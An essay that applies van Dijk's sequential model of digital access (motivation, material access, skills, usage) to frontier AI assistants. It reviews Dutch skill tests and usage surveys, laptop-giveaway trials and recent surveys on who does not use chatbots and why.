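# Van Dijk's sequential access model applied to frontier AI assistants: what equal access leaves unequal

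## Van Dijk's four kinds of access

The digital divide is the gap between people who have and use digital technology and people who do not. The term came into use in the United States in the mid-1990s, when most concern was about who owned a computer and who could get online. Jan van Dijk, a Dutch sociologist of communication at the University of Twente, has argued since 1999 that there are four kinds of access: wanting the technology, having the equipment, knowing how to work with it, and having the time and occasion to use it. He expects large differences in who benefits even in a society that supplies the equipment to everyone. His evidence comes from computers and the internet, but we can now also ask whether some people would gain more than others if everyone had the same AI assistant, such as ChatGPT.

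A frontier AI assistant is a conversational or agentic product that runs on one of the most capable AI models available at the time. Agentic products carry out tasks over many steps as well as answering questions. Examples of frontier assistants include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Equal access means that everyone can use the same assistant, on the same plan and with the same limits, at no prohibitive cost. This is stricter than everyone having some assistant, since a free plan with a low cap is not equal to a paid plan with a high one. In van Dijk's terms, equal access equalizes material access but not motivation, skills or usage.

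### From a list of barriers to a theory

Van Dijk's theory began as a list of four barriers to access in the first edition of *The Network Society* (1999). He returned to them with Kenneth Hacker, an American communication scholar, in *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon* (2003). In their account, people may lack basic experience of the technology because it bores them, frightens them or looks unattractive ("mental access"). They may own no computer or connection ("material access"). They may lack skills because the technology is not user-friendly or because nobody taught or helped them ("skills access"). Or they may have no significant opportunity to use it ("usage access").

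In their view, public debate focused too narrowly on material access. People treated the mental barrier as a temporary problem of the old and the unemployed, reduced skills to operating the machine, and regarded differences in usage as free choice. Van Dijk predicted in 1999 that once a society had wholly or partly solved the problems of motivation and ownership, the main problem would become differences in skill and use.

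Van Dijk and Hacker had decent data for part of this. American and Dutch official statistics showed ownership gaps by income, education and age widening through the 1980s and 1990s. They expected those gaps to narrow largely on their own, since ownership can't grow much in a group where nearly everyone already has a computer. A 1998 Dutch survey gave them reason to think that gaps in skills would be different. Household income was the strongest predictor of owning the equipment, but it mattered less or not at all for skills and use, where age and gender became more important. If the barriers have different causes, spending money to lower one won't necessarily lower the next.

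The Dutch government researchers who ran that survey drew the opposite conclusion from it. They pointed out that differences in skill and use were smaller than differences in ownership and looked like old inequalities in a new setting, so they saw no need for the state to intervene. Van Dijk and Hacker thought this conclusion was premature because it relied on a snapshot of a fast-changing technology. But they also admitted that they had no time series to show skill and usage gaps growing, so their central forecast was still unconfirmed in 2003.

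*The Deepening Divide* (2005) turned the list into a causal theory, which van Dijk calls resources and appropriation theory. "Appropriation" is the whole process of making a technology one's own, from wanting it to using it. The book renamed "mental access" as "motivational access". It also draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's Matthew effect, named after the gospel verse about giving more to those who already have. In *The “Matthew Effect” and the Rise of Usage Gaps*, van Dijk applies it to mean that people with a head start in existing resources get more out of a new one. He thought the effect was strongest and most lasting in usage, where he expected a "usage gap" in which some groups systematically use the technology for work, business and study, while others use it for simpler purposes and much more for entertainment. He again wrote that he could not prove such gaps were growing.

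By 2020 most people in rich countries were online, but van Dijk still held to his claim. *The Digital Divide*, a textbook he published that year, keeps the same four phases and argues that the divide will remain even when everybody owns and has mastered the technology. Büchi (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes its bluntest version of this claim, that "the problem only starts when everybody has a computer, smartphone or Internet connection". Büchi admired the book but had two complaints that also apply to AI. First, many of its causal claims rest on surveys that observe people only once, which cannot show whether access came before advantage or after it. Second, digital-inequality researchers have never settled when a difference becomes an inequality. For example, if one person uses an assistant for tax law and another for song lyrics, that difference alone doesn't show that either is worse off.

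### The causal model

Van Dijk borrows his starting point from the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that large and lasting inequalities run between paired categories of people, such as managers and employees, more than between individuals with different talents. Van Dijk (2013), in *A theory of the digital divide*, builds on this with five statements, which in paraphrase run:

1. Unequal categories in society give people unequal resources.
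2. Unequal resources cause unequal access to digital technology.
3. The characteristics of the technology also affect how unequal access is.
4. Unequal access leads to unequal participation in society.
5. Unequal participation reinforces the categories and the distribution of resources.

Some of the categories are personal: age, gender, ethnicity, intelligence, personality and health. Others are positional, meaning they come with a person's place in society: job, education, household and country. The same person can be advantaged in some categories and disadvantaged in others. Van Dijk's example is a poor, single young Jamaican woman who works as a teacher in Britain. Her youth, occupation and country of residence favour her, while her income, gender, minority status and perhaps living alone count against her.

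Van Dijk prefers to explain inequality through categories of people rather than individual traits, and an example about children shows why. Boys tend to grab a new device first, and their sisters let them operate it. The boys get more practice than the girls and become more skilled, and years later men hold most of the technical jobs. A survey of adults would record the outcome, that women are "less technical", but not how it came about.

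Five kinds of resource link the categories to access. Temporal resources are hours to spend on the technology. Material resources are income and possessions. Mental resources are technical ability and motivation, social resources are people who can help, and cultural resources are the status and tastes that make a technology seem meant for people like oneself. Different resources matter at different stages, as van Dijk explains in the second edition of *The Network Society*, so the four kinds of access cannot be reduced to a single measure of wealth.

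| Kind of access | What it takes | Resources that weigh most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivation | Wanting to use the technology, without anxiety or distrust getting in the way | Any of the five |
| Material access | A device and connection, plus the accounts and subscriptions that go with them | Income, time, helpful contacts |
| Skills | Operating the technology, finding and judging information, using it for one's own goals | Mental first, then social and cultural |
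| Usage | Actual use: how often, how long, for how many purposes and of what kind | Time, social and cultural resources |

Material access covers more than hardware. In *Physical Access*, Van Dijk distinguishes physical access, which is access to a machine and a network, from conditional access, which is access to a particular program or its contents that requires a payment or password. He noticed in 2005 that companies sold equipment and connections cheaply and made their money afterward. For AI assistants, nearly all differences in material access are conditional. Most people who might use one already own a phone that can run it, but they differ in whether they have an account and which plan they are on.

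Van Dijk also divides skills into levels. The lowest is operational skill, or "button knowledge". Above it are information skills, for searching, selecting and evaluating information, and strategic skills, for using the technology to achieve a personal or professional goal. He later added other types, but his main point remained that the higher skills are more unequally distributed and depend heavily on education and on literacy in the old media.

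The goal of the whole process is participation, which Van Dijk divides into economic, social, political, cultural, spatial and institutional fields, with examples ranging from finding a job to claiming a citizen's rights. In a 2011 survey, he and his colleague Alexander van Deursen asked Dutch internet users about ten possible benefits, such as getting a job after an online application or buying something more cheaply than in a shop. The average user reported four of the ten. Users with low education reported 3.5 and those with high education 4.3, a modest difference. The gap between age groups was larger, with 5.1 for users aged 16 to 35 and 2.8 for those over 55. The survey counts a discount and a job equally, and it doesn't measure what the same people would have achieved offline.

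In Van Dijk's model, the benefits people gain from one technology help them take up the next. A better job, for example, brings income, contacts and practice. This feedback is the most important part of the theory for anyone worried about the long run, but it has the least direct evidence because testing it means following the same people for years.

Van Dijk's third statement covers the effect of the technology itself. Complexity and expense widen the gaps, as do software and services that suit some languages and cultures better than others. Having many functions in one machine can narrow or widen the gaps, because almost everyone can find a use for a computer, but two people can use the same computer for extremely different things. Van Dijk treats these features as changeable, and he wrote in 2013 that a decade of easier hardware and software had reduced the gaps in skills and usage. His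 theory therefore allows that an assistant could shrink those later gaps by being easy to use. A product that takes requests in ordinary language is simple to use, but it is also about as multifunctional as a technology can be, which on van Dijk's account can widen the gaps.

### What the sequence claims

Each kind of access is necessary for the later ones but does not guarantee them. Using the technology requires motivation, equipment and skills, but a person who has all three may still not use it for lack of need, time or occasion. Van Dijk cites usage data on skilled owners who used their computers only once or twice a week. The University of Twente, whose researchers still work with the model, describes the phases as sequential and conditional, and adds that motivation and equipment do not automatically lead to skill, varied use or benefits.

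Free equipment, then, can help only people who were held back by not having it, and only if they also get past the barriers of skill and usage. Training is limited in the same way, because a course does not help someone who cannot afford the product or does not want it.

In *A Framework for Digital Divide Research*, Van Dijk calls the stages both "cumulative" and "successive", which are separate claims. "Cumulative" means that a person can't reach a later stage without the earlier ones. "Successive" means that as an innovation spreads through a population, the most pressing obstacle moves from motivation towards usage. The stages could be cumulative without being successive. For example, if a company doubled its prices five years after launch, material access would become the main obstacle again, although each person would still need all four kinds of access in the same order.

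Van Dijk himself observed that people learn most digital skills through practice, among family and colleagues, and seldom from courses, so some use has to come before much skill. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that each stage is strictly necessary for the next. The model can be repaired by treating the stages as matters of degree, so that a little skill permits a little use and the use builds more skill. Van Dijk would probably accept this, since he insists that nearly all digital inequality is relative. But it weakens the order of the stages, and whether the barriers keep that order for AI assistants is an open question.

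Van Dijk (2006), in *Digital divide research, achievements and shortcomings*, says that the sequence repeats "wholly or partly" with each innovation, so people return to an earlier stage, though not necessarily to the first. His example was broadband, which richer and better-educated households took up first, as they had the personal computer and the dial-up connection before it. He conceded that it is hard to say where one innovation ends and the next begins, and it is harder still with AI assistants because companies release new models every few months. An office worker who goes from asking a chatbot questions to handing whole tasks to an agent restarts from the second stage. The worker does not need persuading that AI is worth having, but may need a more expensive plan and will have to learn to check much longer pieces of work.

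### Three levels of divide and two forecasts

Other researchers divide digital inequality into three levels. The first-level divide is inequality in having the technology. The second-level divide, a term the communication scholar Eszter Hargittai coined in 2002, is inequality in skills and use. The third-level divide is inequality in the benefits people get from use. *Motivation and Digital Literacy in Technology Use* (2025) links this third divide mainly to education, income and social status, with better-educated and richer people tending to gain more. Van Dijk's material access belongs to the first level, his skills and usage to the second, and participation to the third. Motivation doesn't clearly fit any of these levels, which is a reason to keep his four stages alongside them.

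Researchers have begun to apply both vocabularies to AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) uses the first two levels and finds that the causes of second-level divides in AI use are less clear than the differences in adoption. In *Emerging generative AI divide*, Nakagomi, Abe and Tabuchi (2026) sort the factors behind use and the reasons for non-use into personal, positional and resource-based categories, much as van Dijk does.

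In 2001 the political scientist Pippa Norris set out two rival forecasts of how the first-level divide ends. Under normalisation, group differences grow early on, then disappear as everyone catches up. Under stratification, the lower groups start lower and finish lower, and some may never reach 90 percent adoption. Van Dijk adds two tipping points. At around 20 to 25 percent adoption, a network becomes worth joining, better-off and younger people join quickly, and the gap widens. At about two-thirds, the leading groups are near saturation, the others catch up, and the gap narrows.

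Van Dijk judged in 2013 that normalisation described physical access to the internet in the Netherlands and other rich countries, while stratification fitted poorer countries better. Later Dutch figures support his judgment. In the University of Twente's *the digital society not for everyone* (2024), van Deursen reports that 98 percent of the population has the necessary devices and internet access, but adds that people may have the equipment and motivation and still lack skills or support. Physical access can therefore normalise in a society while skills remain stratified.

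Stratification can occur even when everyone is online. In his 2017 encyclopedia entry *Digital Divide*, van Dijk describes a version in which some groups permanently stay ahead in access to more advanced and expensive media. That version fits a product whose best models keep changing, but equal access as defined above would rule it out.

### A worked example

The central claim is easier to test with some arithmetic. Suppose a person benefits from an assistant only after passing all four stages. The chance of benefiting is then the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the person has passed the earlier ones. Van Dijk gives no such formula; the multiplication is an interpretation of the theory, and the numbers below are invented.

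In a hypothetical advantaged group H, the chances of passing the motivation, material access, skills and usage stages are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8. Their product is 0.547, so about 55 in 100 members benefit. In a disadvantaged group L, the chances are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and their product is 0.105. Full material access for everybody would raise the second chance to 1 in both groups.

| | Group H | Group L | Ratio | Gap |
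| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unequal material access | 0.547 | 0.105 | 5.2 | 44 points |
| Full material access for both | 0.576 | 0.175 | 3.3 | 40 points |
| Full material access, and L's skills raised to 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.280 | 2.1 | 30 points |

Equal access helps group L a lot. Two-thirds more of its members benefit than before, and the ratio between the groups falls from 5.2 to 3.3. But the gap only falls from 44 points to 40. Both measures are correct, but the policy looks like a success if you report the ratio and seems to have barely mattered if you report the gap.

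Van Dijk finds the gap between groups more telling than their relative rates of growth. In *Physical Access* he imagines a poor country that goes from 0.1 to 2 percent online while a rich one goes from 20 to 40. The poor country has grown ten times as fast, yet the gap has nearly doubled, from about 20 points to 38. He also mentions a compromise, the odds ratio, which compares each group's chance of having something with its chance of not having it. In the invented example, the odds ratio for benefiting falls from 10.3 to 6.4. It seems best to give both the ratio and the gap wherever the data allow, because neither can be worked out from the other.

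The starting point matters as much as the measure. Suppose the assistant is new and expensive, so that only 50% of the motivated people in group H have it and 30% of those in group L. Before the policy, 29 in 100 people benefit in H and 5 in 100 in L, a gap of 24 points. Full access again raises these figures to 57.6 and 17.5 in 100, but the gap widens to 40 points because more people in H were ready to use the assistant and lacked only access. Providing a new technology for free can therefore benefit every group while increasing the gap between them.

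The third row of the table shows how the stages work together. Raising L's skills to H's level without changing material access would lift its result from 0.105 to 0.168, a gain of about 6 points. Full material access alone would add 7 points, and doing both would add 17.5, because the people who gain access would also benefit from the higher skills.

All of this assumes that giving people the assistant doesn't change the other chances. It might lower them, if the last people to receive it also know the least about what to do with it. It might equally raise them, because people learn by using, and an assistant that explains itself patiently could improve group L's skills as much as the training programme assumed in the third row. Even then, 30 points of the gap would remain, all from motivation and usage.

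## What happened once most people were online

The Netherlands is a good place to check van Dijk's forecast because most people there got online early. More than 80 percent of Dutch households had an internet connection in 2007, and 91 percent had one in 2010. Much of the research also comes from there, including work by van Dijk's own group at the University of Twente. The evidence is therefore unusually detailed, but it comes mainly from one rich country, and the people who collected it already expected skills and usage to stay unequal.

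### Nine assignments in a university office

Most surveys measure digital skills by asking people how skilled they are. Van Dijk and van Deursen distrusted these self-assessments, so between 2007 and 2010 they brought 306 people into a university office, gave them nine online assignments and recorded which ones they finished. The assignments took about an hour and a half and dealt with government services in the first round, leisure in the second and health in the third. Each had a single correct answer or action, and anyone who gave up or ran out of time failed it.

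The researchers tested four skills. Two are "medium-related", meaning they concern the internet itself. These are operational skill, such as saving a file or filling in a form, and formal skill, which is finding one's way through links, menus and windows. The other two, information skill and strategic skill, are "content-related". In one information task, people had to find out which document they would need to replace a stolen passport. In one strategic task, they received three political opinions, on nuclear energy, child care allowance and dual nationality, and had half an hour to rank three Dutch parties by how well they matched those opinions.

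*Measuring Digital Skills* (van Deursen and van Dijk, 2008) reports the first round of tests, in which 109 participants completed on average 80 percent of the operational tasks, 72 percent of the formal, 62 percent of the information and 25 percent of the strategic. Van Dijk later quoted these percentages as if they covered all of the more than 300 people tested. *Rethinking Internet skills* (van Deursen, van Dijk and Peters, 2011) pools the three rounds and gives the correct figures for the whole group. They are a little lower for information skill and a little higher for strategic skill, but the pattern is the same.

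| Skill | All three rounds | First round, low education | First round, medium education | First round, high education |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational | 75% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Formal | 75% | 55% | 72% | 85% |
| Information | 53% | 48% | 59% | 76% |
| Strategic | 30% | 10% | 11% | 50% |

Education predicted every skill. The gap between people with low and high education was 27 to 30 points for the first three skills and 40 points for strategic skill. The ratio of high-education to low-education scores rose from 1.4 for operational skill to about 5 for strategic skill. Van Dijk's claim that the higher skills are more unequal clearly holds for strategic skill, but the gap in points was no larger for information skill than for formal skill. The ratio of 5 is uncertain, because each person did only two strategic tasks and the 32 people with low education completed about six of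 their 64. Surprisingly, people with medium education did hardly better than people with low education. The highly educated were ahead of everyone else on these tasks, which is a different problem from a small minority falling behind.

In the health round, described in Van Deursen's *Internet Skills Performance Tests* (2011), only 28 percent of the 88 participants correctly answered a question about whether to start antiviral treatment for Lyme disease. People with less education tended to type a broad search term such as "tick" and look no further than the first three results. Only a quarter could find a home care organisation in Enschede with a programme for people with dementia and impaired hearing. According to the University of Twente's *Low level of internet skills is alarming* (2010), participants across the tests did not evaluate the information they found in over 90 percent of cases.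 Some took facts about the national government from a website for school pupils.

Older people were much worse at operating the internet: in the first round, people over 55 completed 64 percent of the operational tasks, while people under 30 completed 92 percent. But when van Deursen and colleagues compared people with equal medium-related skills, the older ones did better on content. They estimated this with a path model, a set of linked regressions that splits an effect into direct and indirect parts, measured in standard deviations. The direct effect of age on content skills was +0.37. The indirect effect was −0.67 (from age to medium-related skills) times 0.77 (from medium-related skills to content skills), or about −0.52. The total effect was −0.15, so older people still had slightly weaker content skills overall.

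Van Deursen and his co-authors concluded that older people would do well on content skills if someone taught them to operate the medium. That may be too optimistic, because a 70-year-old who handles a browser as well as a 25-year-old is unusual for that age and might be good at finding information for the same reasons. The model controls for education but not for general ability or past office work.

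People who had been online for more years had somewhat better medium-related skills, but their content skills were no better after controlling for education and age. Weekly hours online made no significant difference to either. Van Dijk's view that people learn digital skills mostly through practice therefore seems true of using buttons and menus, but much less true of judging a source. The evidence also counts against the hope that the problem will disappear as older generations die. Van Deursen, Görzig and colleagues (2014), in *Primary School Children's Internet Skills*, gave similar tests to Dutch primary school children and also found adequate basic skills but inadequate advanced ones.

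Men and women performed equally well on the tests. But when van Deursen and van Dijk asked first-round participants to rate their own internet skills, men gave themselves 3.80 out of 5 and women 3.38. A survey based on those ratings would have shown a gender gap in skill that the tests did not find.

The tests have limits, some of which make the gaps look too small. The researchers only invited people who used the internet at least monthly for something besides email, which excluded about a fifth of the Dutch population. Between 19 and 32 percent of those invited took part, all from the Twente region. A bigger problem is that nobody gave the same people comparable tasks on paper. Van Deursen and van Dijk admit they cannot tell whether weak information and strategic skills are specific to the internet or would show up just as much in a library. Their strategic tasks require reading, planning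 and some knowledge of how government works. If the gap in these abilities predates the internet, the tests show that going online did not remove it, but not that going online made it worse.

### More hours online, on different things

In the 1980s and 1990s, people with more education dominated computer and internet use. By 2010 this had reversed, at least in leisure time. Van Dijk reports that Dutch people with low education spent 3.2 hours of their free time online each day, compared with 2.6 hours for those with high education. Measured by hours alone, the digital divide would seem to have closed and then opened in the other direction.

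For *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage*, van Deursen and van Dijk (2014) surveyed 1,481 people in September 2011. People with high education spent about 0.8 hours a day less online in their free time than people with low education of the same age, sex, income and employment status. Disabled people spent 1.5 hours more than employed people. The question left out time at work and in class, where employed people and students often use the internet, so the figures do not show who was online longer overall.

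Van Deursen and van Dijk then looked at what people did with the time. They sorted online activities into seven types and asked how often people did each on a five-point scale from "never" to "daily". People with high education scored about 0.25 points higher than people with low education on looking for information and 0.22 points higher on personal development, which covers courses, independent learning and job hunting. They scored 0.51 points lower on gaming and 0.21 points lower on social interaction. The two groups did not differ significantly on news, shopping or general leisure. An earlier Dutch survey of 31 applications gave a similar result. Chatting and online gaming were the only two that people with low education used significantly more, and both take up a lot of time, which helps to explain the extra hours.

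The usage gap between education groups was small. Except for gaming, the significant differences were about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Age mattered far more. People over 65 scored 0.8 points lower than people under 30 on personal development and 1.3 points lower on social interaction. Van Deursen and van Dijk expect the age gap to shrink as today's young people age and older people take up new activities, but they expect the education gap to last. Those predictions are plausible, but a survey from a single month can't confirm them.

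The pattern was similar in other countries. A Swiss survey in 2000, which van Dijk cites in *The Deepening Divide*, found that 72 percent of users with low education used the internet for entertainment, compared with 35 percent of those with high education. For information, the figures were 53 percent for users with low education and 64 percent for those with high education. *Modeling the second-level digital divide* (Büchi, Just and Latzer, 2016) analysed surveys from five more countries where access gaps were narrowing and also found that the divide had shifted from access to usage.

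In 2003 and 2005, van Dijk could not say whether these differences widened over time. His group repeated its Dutch surveys from 2010 to 2013. The University of Twente's page *Jan van Dijk* lists the two resulting studies, both from 2015. One title states that internet skill levels increased but gaps widened, and the other refers to "increasing inequalities in what we do online". These findings support his forecast, but they cover only four years, and each survey had different respondents.

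Calling these differences in use an inequality requires judging which uses are worth more. Van Deursen and van Dijk openly judge activities that help with work, study or a person's position in society to be more beneficial than entertainment. Social interaction, which people with low education did more of, is harder to classify. In van Dijk's own theory, helpful contacts are a resource, and a person who spends an hour chatting may be keeping up friendships that later lead to a job. Gaming fits the argument better, but the survey doesn't show what people would otherwise have done with the time, and they may have lost nothing if they would have watched television instead.

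### Giving away the hardware

Surveys and laboratory tests compare people who differ in many ways besides access. A randomised trial avoids this problem by giving equipment to people chosen at random and comparing them with the rest. Two well-known projects did this with computers for children.

*Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Home Computers on Academic Achievement among Schoolchildren* (Fairlie and Robinson, 2013) reports an experiment with 1,123 pupils in grades 6 to 10 at 15 Californian schools, none of whom had a computer at home. Half received one immediately, and the others got theirs after the study ended. Computer ownership and use rose substantially in the first group, but grades, test scores, credits earned, attendance and disciplinary records did not change. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest effects in either direction. The children with new computers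 did not spend more time on homework.

Peru's government gave laptops to rural primary schools under the One Laptop per Child programme. In *Technology and Child Development*, Julián Cristia and colleagues evaluated the results in more than 300 schools after about 15 months. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used them much more at school and at home. Their scores in mathematics and language did not improve, although they did somewhat better on tests of general cognitive skills. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Santiago Cueto and colleagues (2024) later followed 531 schools for ten years and found no significant effect on academic performance, finishing school or going to university. The pupils did become better at using computers, but the gains in cognitive skills no longer appeared.

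Neither trial was designed to measure the gap that van Dijk writes about. Fairlie and Robinson enrolled only children without a home computer, and the Peruvian trial compared poor rural schools with each other, so neither could show directly whether the recipients caught up with better-off children. But the better-off children were outside the trials and already had whatever advantage a computer gave them. If a free computer did not improve the recipients' grades, it cannot have narrowed the gap in grades between them and those children.

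Van Dijk would say that the children lacked the skills, help or occasion to turn a computer into better schoolwork. The Peruvian follow-up fits this account quite well, since the laptops gave pupils only operational skill and their teachers made little use of the technology in lessons. A simpler explanation is that a home computer isn't much use for schoolwork, even for children with every other advantage, so there was no benefit for the later barriers to block. The trials cannot separate the two explanations, because neither compared free equipment plus training with free equipment alone. They do show that supplying equipment was not enough to raise school results, though school results are only one of the benefits in van Dijk's theory.

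### Testing the sequence itself

Gaps in skills and usage could persist even if van Dijk was wrong about the order of the stages. Some Dutch figures fit that order poorly. In 2011, when nearly all Dutch households were connected, 47 percent of the people who had never used the internet or had given it up said they were not interested, and only 15 percent mentioned a lack of skills. Just 7 percent of non-users were prepared to go online in future. For society as a whole, the main obstacle had shifted to skills and usage, as van Dijk predicted, but the people still offline were mostly stuck at the first stage.

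In *Toward a Multifaceted Model of Internet Access for Understanding Digital Divides* (2015), van Deursen and van Dijk tested all four kinds of access together in a representative Dutch sample. They found that motivation and material access remained relevant throughout the process of taking up the internet. Each kind of access had its own causes, and the four also affected one another. They therefore recommended that governments work on material access, skills and usage at the same time. The findings support the claim that the stages are cumulative, but fit less well with the claim that they are successive.

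Material access had not become equal in the Netherlands either. Van Deursen and van Dijk (2019), in *The first-level digital divide shifts...*, found that the first-level divide was still a problem in one of the world's richest countries. Nearly everyone had a connection, but people differed in their devices and in what they could afford to keep running. The Dutch gaps in skills and usage therefore arose when physical access was nearly universal but not equal in the sense used here. Worse equipment might explain some of those gaps, but none of the Dutch studies above can show how much.

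The most ambitious test came from van Deursen, Helsper and colleagues (2017), in *The Compoundness and Sequentiality of Digital Inequality*. In November 2014 they surveyed 1,101 Dutch internet users about their skills, 12 kinds of internet use and 12 matching kinds of benefit, or outcomes. The uses and outcomes were economic, cultural, social or personal. For example, one economic use was looking for a job online, and a matching outcome was finding a job that the person could not have found offline. The researchers fitted path models to see whether skills led to uses and uses to outcomes.

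The models fitted the data well in all four areas. People who reported better operational skills also reported better skills in finding information, dealing with others online and creating content. Social and content-creation skills were in turn associated with more use, and more use with more benefit. Education, age, gender and employment were linked to uses and outcomes through skills, but several also had direct links. People with more education reported more economic benefits of most kinds, even after the models accounted for their skills and uses. This fits Van Dijk's view that resources matter at every stage, and it means that equal skills would not have produced equal benefits.

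The study has serious limits as a test of the sequence, though. Everyone in the sample was already online, and the researchers did not measure motivation or the quality of access, so they tested van Dijk's sequence only from skills onward. They also surveyed people only once. Someone who often sells things online will get better at it, so the data would look much the same whether skill led to use or use led to skill. A well-fitting path model doesn't settle this, because a model with some of its arrows reversed can fit equally well.

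The results also depend on how the survey measured skills. Respondents rated statements such as "I know how to bookmark a website", a method that the laboratory tests had shown to be unreliable. Men scored higher on operational skills, although men and women had performed equally well in the laboratory. Skill in creating content was associated with all 12 kinds of use, including shopping for insurance. Knowing how to design a website probably doesn't help anyone compare insurance policies, so that score may simply identify confident and frequent users. The survey also put people with secondary and university education in the same group, which probably hides part of the effect of education, because the largest difference in strategic skill in the laboratory was between those two levels.

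The last problem is in the link from uses to outcomes. When a person never engaged in a use, the researchers scored the matching outcome as zero, reasoning that nobody can get a job through an online search without searching online. That is true, but scoring outcomes this way builds part of the correlation into the data.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 80 out of 100 people never look for courses online, so they score 1 for use ("never") and 0 for benefit. The other 20 include one person for each combination of the four higher levels of use and five levels of benefit. Among these 20, more frequent use brings no extra benefit. Yet across all 100 people, the correlation between use and benefit is 0.79. This built-in correlation is weaker when use is more common. If only 20 people never look for courses and the other 80 are spread evenly over the same combinations,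 it falls to 0.49.

The published figures follow this pattern. The four least reported uses (education, cultural belonging, employment and health) had correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 with their matching outcomes, compared with 0.48 to 0.56 for the eight more common uses. The example does not reproduce the researchers' calculation, because the real scales combine several questions and most of the outcome scores were transformed before analysis. Some of the association is probably genuine. Measuring how much would require looking only at people who engage in a use at all and testing whether those who do more of it, or do it more skilfully, get more out of it.

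*Multidimensional Digital Inequalities* notes that the sequence may loop several times and that several kinds of access may act in parallel. It sensibly proposes keeping a fixed order only where there is a plausible theoretical reason for one. How often people use the internet depends on whether they have a connection, but there is no comparable reason why skill must come before use.

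## Motivation: who wants to use an AI assistant

Van Dijk puts motivation first because people don't buy a technology or learn to use it unless they want to use it. Motivation was hard to study separately with early computers, because a person who called them useless might also have been unable to afford one. It is easier to study with free AI assistants, since anyone with a phone and an internet connection can open ChatGPT or Gemini within a minute. People who know this and still don't use them usually have some reason other than price.

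People who don't want to use an AI assistant may see no use for one, distrust its answers or feel anxious about it. They may object to AI on principle, or expect teachers and colleagues to disapprove. A ban at work or school limits access rather than motivation, because it also stops people who want to use an assistant, though surveys often list bans alongside these other reasons for not using AI.

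### Reasons for not using a chatbot

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 51 percent said they never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). That share ranged from 34 percent among adults under 30 to 77 percent among those 65 and over. Two-thirds of the non-users, or about a third of all adults, thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

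Pew asked the non-users whether each of five possible reasons was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. Lack of interest came first, as it had among Dutch people who were offline in 2011. Only 3 percent gave fear of being judged as a major reason. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* has comparable figures for the European Union in 2025, and Spain's national statistics institute, INE, has them for Spain.

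| Source | What counts as a reason | No interest or need | Does not know how | Privacy or security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | Major reasons | 60% | 29% | 54% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, US | Major or minor reasons | 83% | 55% | 79% |
| Eurostat, EU | Main reason only | 64% | 14% | 7% |
| INE, Spain | Any reason | 67% | 43% | 44% |

The share of non-users who do not know how to use AI ranges from 14 to 55 percent, and much of that spread comes from how surveys ask the question. The two American rows, for example, describe the same people. People can therefore cite the Eurostat figure to argue that non-use is a free choice, or the highest American figure to argue for training.

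Lack of interest and lack of know-how also overlap. If 83 percent of American non-users gave lack of interest as at least a minor reason and 55 percent gave lack of know-how, at least 38 percent must have given both. Some of them may have lost interest because they couldn't see how to start, and others may never have learned because they weren't interested.

Older people are probably less likely to know how to use an AI assistant. *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가* (Lee, 2026) cites an official South Korean survey of 50,750 people aged three and over, 55.5 percent of whom did not use generative AI. About half of those non-users had no interest or need. Among non-users aged 60 and over, about a quarter said they did not know how to use it.

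Van Dijk counts distrust and anxiety as barriers to motivation, but many people use AI despite both. Young Americans use chatbots most, yet *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that they are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society and themselves. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 37 percent of adults under 30 expect AI to affect them negatively, compared with 28 percent of those aged 50 and over.

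*No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, by search company founder yegg (2026), cites Gallup figures for Generation Z that show the same pattern over time. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 percent, while the share who never used it fell from 21 to 19 percent. These figures describe the group as a whole, so the angriest individuals may still be the ones who abstain. Worry may also limit how much people use AI rather than whether they use it. In a European survey from early 2026, covered in HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly*, 39 percent named privacy or data protection as a barrier to using it more.

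### The Italian willingness survey

About 94 percent of Italian households have internet access. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) argue that where access is this widespread, the first-level divide is mainly a "willingness divide", a difference in people's readiness to adopt the technology. Between May and August 2025 they surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults recruited through newspapers, social media, mailing lists and messaging apps. Of these, 1,533 had used a chatbot in the past year and 373 had not.

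The researchers sorted the non-users into two groups. The first group consisted of 151 people (40.5 percent) who did not know that chatbots existed or could not use them. The other 222 (59.5 percent) preferred not to use them or saw no point in doing so. People in both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability, but 70 percent of the first group also wanted help understanding and using chatbots. Among the deliberate non-users, 32 percent had no interest in ever using one, compared with 13 percent of the first group. Unwillingness therefore accounts for only about three-fifths of the non-users, and the rest already face a barrier of knowledge or skill.

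Savoldi and colleagues do not break these reasons down by age, gender or education, so we can't tell which groups don't want to use a chatbot and which want to but can't. In their sample, 87 percent of men and 75 percent of women had used one, as had 92 percent of people under 35, 61 percent of those aged 65 and over, 85 percent of graduates and 71 percent of non-graduates. These differences remained when the researchers compared people who were alike in the other respects they measured. Women's odds of being users were then 60 percent lower than men's, graduates' odds were 72 percent higher than non-graduates', and people who placed themselves in a higher socioeconomic bracket had odds 73 percent higher than those in a lower one.

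They also report that the gender gap grows with age, from 5 percentage points among people under 35 to 17 points among those aged 65 and over. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because their published regression gives women the same odds ratio, about 0.44, at every age. A fixed odds ratio produces a small percentage-point gap where nearly everyone uses chatbots and a larger one where many people don't. For example, if 95 percent of young men use chatbots, this ratio implies that about 89 percent of young women do. If 70 percent of older men use them, it implies that about 50 percent of older women do.

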